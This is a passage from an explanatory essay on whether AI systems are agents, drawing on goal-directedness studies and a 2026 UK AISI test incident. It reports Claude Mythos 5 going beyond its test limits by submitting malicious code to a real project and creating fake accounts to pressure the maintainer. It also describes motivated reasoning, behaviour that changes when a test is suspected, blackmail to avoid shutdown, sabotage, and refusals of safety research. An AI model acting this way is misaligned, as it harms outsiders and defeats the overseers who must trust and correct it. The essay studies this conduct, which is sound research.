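Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on which variables researchers include. If researchers leave out a system's actual goal, the method may identify a means to that goal as the goal itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that the method requires researchers to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, without defining the difference. Researchers can describe essentially the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and the method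 finds an agent in one description but not in the other. The paper also describes the method as theoretical rather than usable in practice. These are good reasons to be cautious about the method's result in a particular case, but they have nothing to do with whether the system is computable.

The test also gives unexpected results for simple systems. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts to the consequences of actions, but the finished system generally doesn't,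 because its rules for choosing actions no longer change.

A bacterium might fail the test for the same reason. If the sugar around it became poisonous, the bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, and only natural selection would produce bacteria that didn't. Accounts that tie agency to life treat the bacterium as their clearest example of an agent, but on Kenton and colleagues' definition it may have no better claim to agency than a thermostat.

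Some AI systems can adapt without more training, however, because they can read about a change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea as the basis for what it calls "functional agency", which it separates from conscious experience. The company whose AI agent was moving customer records could test for this kind of agency by telling the agent that the usual command for deleting files now only hides them, and that a different command frees up space. Although both would be running a program, an agent that was deleting files to make room should switch to the new command, while one that was only repeating a familiar sequence of steps would carry on as before.

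## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

The AI agent that deletes files while moving customer records is imaginary, but researchers have tested real systems in similar situations. If agency is the capacity to act towards goals, three kinds of behaviour would be evidence of it: keeping to a goal over many steps, finding another route when one is blocked, and pursuing goals that nobody gave the system. A tool could conceivably do the first two on its user's behalf, but one would not expect it to pursue goals of its own.

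### Days of work

Noticing mistakes and changing plans along the way would be better evidence of pursuing a goal than running for a long time, since a clock can run for years without pursuing anything. Freelancers have to make such corrections on projects for clients, and the *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on this kind of work. It gives them real paid freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting.

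The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, this length has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up, though the tasks cover a narrow range.

These results mainly measure skill. An agent that fails a project may have lost track of the goal, or it may be bad at editing video. But an agent that completes a long project must have directed most of its steps toward the same result, so success is stronger evidence of persistence than failure is against it.

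### Towers of blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate goal-directedness from skill. They define it as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the score for acting at random, and *R*\* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model could reach 18 cm by doing its best, and its towers actually average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

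To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block. Each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful model would measure several times. They then calculated how tall the towers would be if the model were equally careful in the full task.

Eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tested in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't, and built a worse pair of towers than it could have. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest.

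The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the tasks measured something fairly stable. In another test, the tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher elsewhere were generally more likely to rebuild it, although the Gemini models were an exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't use its full abilities.

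Even when they fell short, these models were unlike ordinary tools. A pocket calculator doesn't do a sum less carefully because the sum is part of a longer problem. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would compete with measuring blocks carefully. The experiment measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions, so it can't show whether they had other goals. The models are also old by current standards.

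### A useless key

In a later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a smaller task that allowed closer control. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one square at a time towards a goal on a grid. They then rotated the grid, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal, which is like moving the spot something seems to be heading for. The model did about equally well each time, so it can't have been relying on a habit such as usually going right.

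When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached it in all 100 trials. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

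A system that aimed only to reach the goal would have no reason to prefer the path with the key. The model may have learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. Its preference shows that a model can plan well when a key is needed and still favour a key when it isn't. This doesn't mean that the model had no goal, since people also do things out of habit after the reason has gone.

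Arghal and colleagues could also reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of the grid showing the model's own position and the goal, as well as several of the moves it was about to make. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. This matters to philosophers who think that having beliefs and goals requires the right internal states as well as the right behaviour. They could still deny that a rough map amounts to a belief, but they would have to accept that something inside the model corresponds to where it is going.

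### An attack on a real project

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face found another way when the permitted one failed, and they were not unusual. UK AISI found that every model in one analysis of its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so UK AISI thinks training methods strongly influence cheating.

The most closely studied case comes from UK AISI's tests in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations.

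*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused twice and that the run ended when its time ran out. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

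Mythos 5 had noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and wrongly concluded that this project was part of the test. It called the people it dealt with "personas". If it took them for characters in an exercise, the attack might have been an honest mistake. When the institute first disclosed the incident, it didn't know at what point the model had realised that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

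### Replaying the attack

To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a model's record of its work is periodically condensed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so it couldn't affect anyone.

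With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But it continued to attack, including in every run with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's replays suggest that a warning about real harm has more effect before an attack begins than during it. Infobae reports that such a warning, added to the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of runs in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", and thinks the model's own progress notes convinced it that its approach was sound. Momentum may explain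 why the additions in the other experiment had so little effect, since the model was about to submit the code when they were made.

Mythos 5's momentum is hard for either side to explain. Everitt and colleagues describe the usual distinction in psychology between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on what an action will achieve, and habits, which depend on it less. If the maintainer had no connection with the test, attacking the project was probably a poor way to get the data. A system guided by its goal should have reconsidered for that reason alone, unless it still expected a machine in the simulated network to download the code. But Mythos 5 wasn't just repeating a routine, because it tried a new method when the maintainer refused. It seems to have adapted its methods while sticking rigidly to its plan.

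The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the assigned task.

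Errors can consistently go in one direction without a motive, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. But the researchers suggest that the bias may have arisen because training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job. They had too little information about the training to test this.

### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

One attack could be a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had failed at a permitted task and could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main explanation it gave in its reasoning when it didn't. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the others are from Anthropic.

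| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

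The two models that never delivered malicious code differed in their written reasoning. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 usually reasoned that an attack wouldn't work. Their behaviour alone would not have revealed this difference. The written reasoning is only indicative, however, because it may not reflect what determined the models' behaviour.

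Differences in training could explain why some models attack and others don't. But all eight models are computer programs, and they differed greatly in how closely they followed their instructions. These results make it hard to maintain that AI systems, being programs, simply do what they are told.

### Ends that nobody gave

Mythos 5 chose some of its own sub-goals, such as getting the maintainer to accept the code, but nobody has shown that it had a final goal beyond completing the task. According to Infobae, Anthropic concluded that it had no goals of its own, and Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards the same conclusion. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence of unintended means than of unintended final goals.

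Some experiments come closer to showing the latter. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall earlier test scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Their new cases include models that sabotage code and models that coach whistleblowers, which many people would find more sympathetic. If a company asks a model to process documents and it instead helps an employee report fraud, the company didn't give it that goal, but its developer may have done so by training it to prevent harm.

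Refusals raise the same question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. By the test proposed in the Social Europe article, these refusals might count as real agency, but only if values that come from training can be a system's own.

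### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, also at UK AISI, warn against reading too much into such cases. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Many people were impressed when the chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But when Herbert Terrace and colleagues studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, they found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

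Summerfield and colleagues think that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. A story about a model that blackmails someone to stay switched on is memorable, but a model trained on many stories about rebellious computers may be continuing a familiar plot. To show that the model is pursuing a goal, researchers need comparison conditions in which the supposed goal is absent, and they have to say in advance what a model with the goal would do differently.

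The research on Mythos 5 does better on some of these points. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident hundreds of times with different information and compared several models. Anthropic did something similar. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0–13% of Anthropic's replays from one point, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. So the situation alone didn't produce the behaviour.

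The research is weaker on theory, because "motivated reasoning" is a term for a human failing and the evidence about its cause in models is indirect. All the scenarios involved hacking, so Mythos 5 might behave quite differently on other tasks, such as planning a holiday. Opus 5, one of the AI models under test, also ran the simulations and classified the results.

Small changes to a question can change the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did. A sceptic could say that a model has no settled view for its behaviour to contradict, only different responses to different prompts.

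Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs in the simulated scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may not show what it would do to a real person. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the test might be about its conduct. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less, and the researchers can't tell whether they are better behaved or better at spotting tests. UK AISI gives the same warning about models that show no sign of sabotage.

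However, behaviour that changes under observation doesn't show that a system has no goals. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, but they are still trying to get somewhere. Such changes do make a system's goals harder to identify, because a model that behaves well in a test could have good aims or could be responding to the test itself.

### How much can the tool view accommodate?

Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept much of this evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while humans still set its objectives and limits. The term covers an agent that completes a freelance project or fetches a key to open a door. It also fits the evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task it was given.

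But a tool in the ordinary sense does only what a user makes it do, and nobody made Mythos 5 attack an outsider. Mythos 5 created the fake accounts because the maintainer had refused the code, and to predict this an observer would have to know what it was trying to achieve. This makes it hard to defend the tool view by calling the attack a malfunction, like a chainsaw kicking back, since a chainsaw doesn't try another approach when the first fails. The idea of an agentic tool doesn't quite cover the attack either, because the system went beyond the limits that humans had set.

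A narrower tool view has not been refuted. It holds that AI systems choose their means but humans supply their final goals. Refuting it would require a model that pursues the same unrequested result across unrelated tasks, different users and different instructions, and that changes its methods when they stop working. The evidence from Mythos 5 doesn't show this behaviour, but arguments about AI risk such as Russell's don't depend on it.

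None of these tests is about consciousness. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* (Chella, 2026) points out that a system may act as an agent without being able to feel, and that evidence of agency can't replace evidence of feeling. In one simulated scenario, Mythos 5 wrote "Deep breath" in its reasoning after several routes had failed, then reconsidered its options. Mythos 5 doesn't breathe, and it could have learned the phrase from people writing about difficult moments, so the phrase is very weak evidence that it felt frustrated. The change of plan that followed is some evidence that it was still pursuing the goal.
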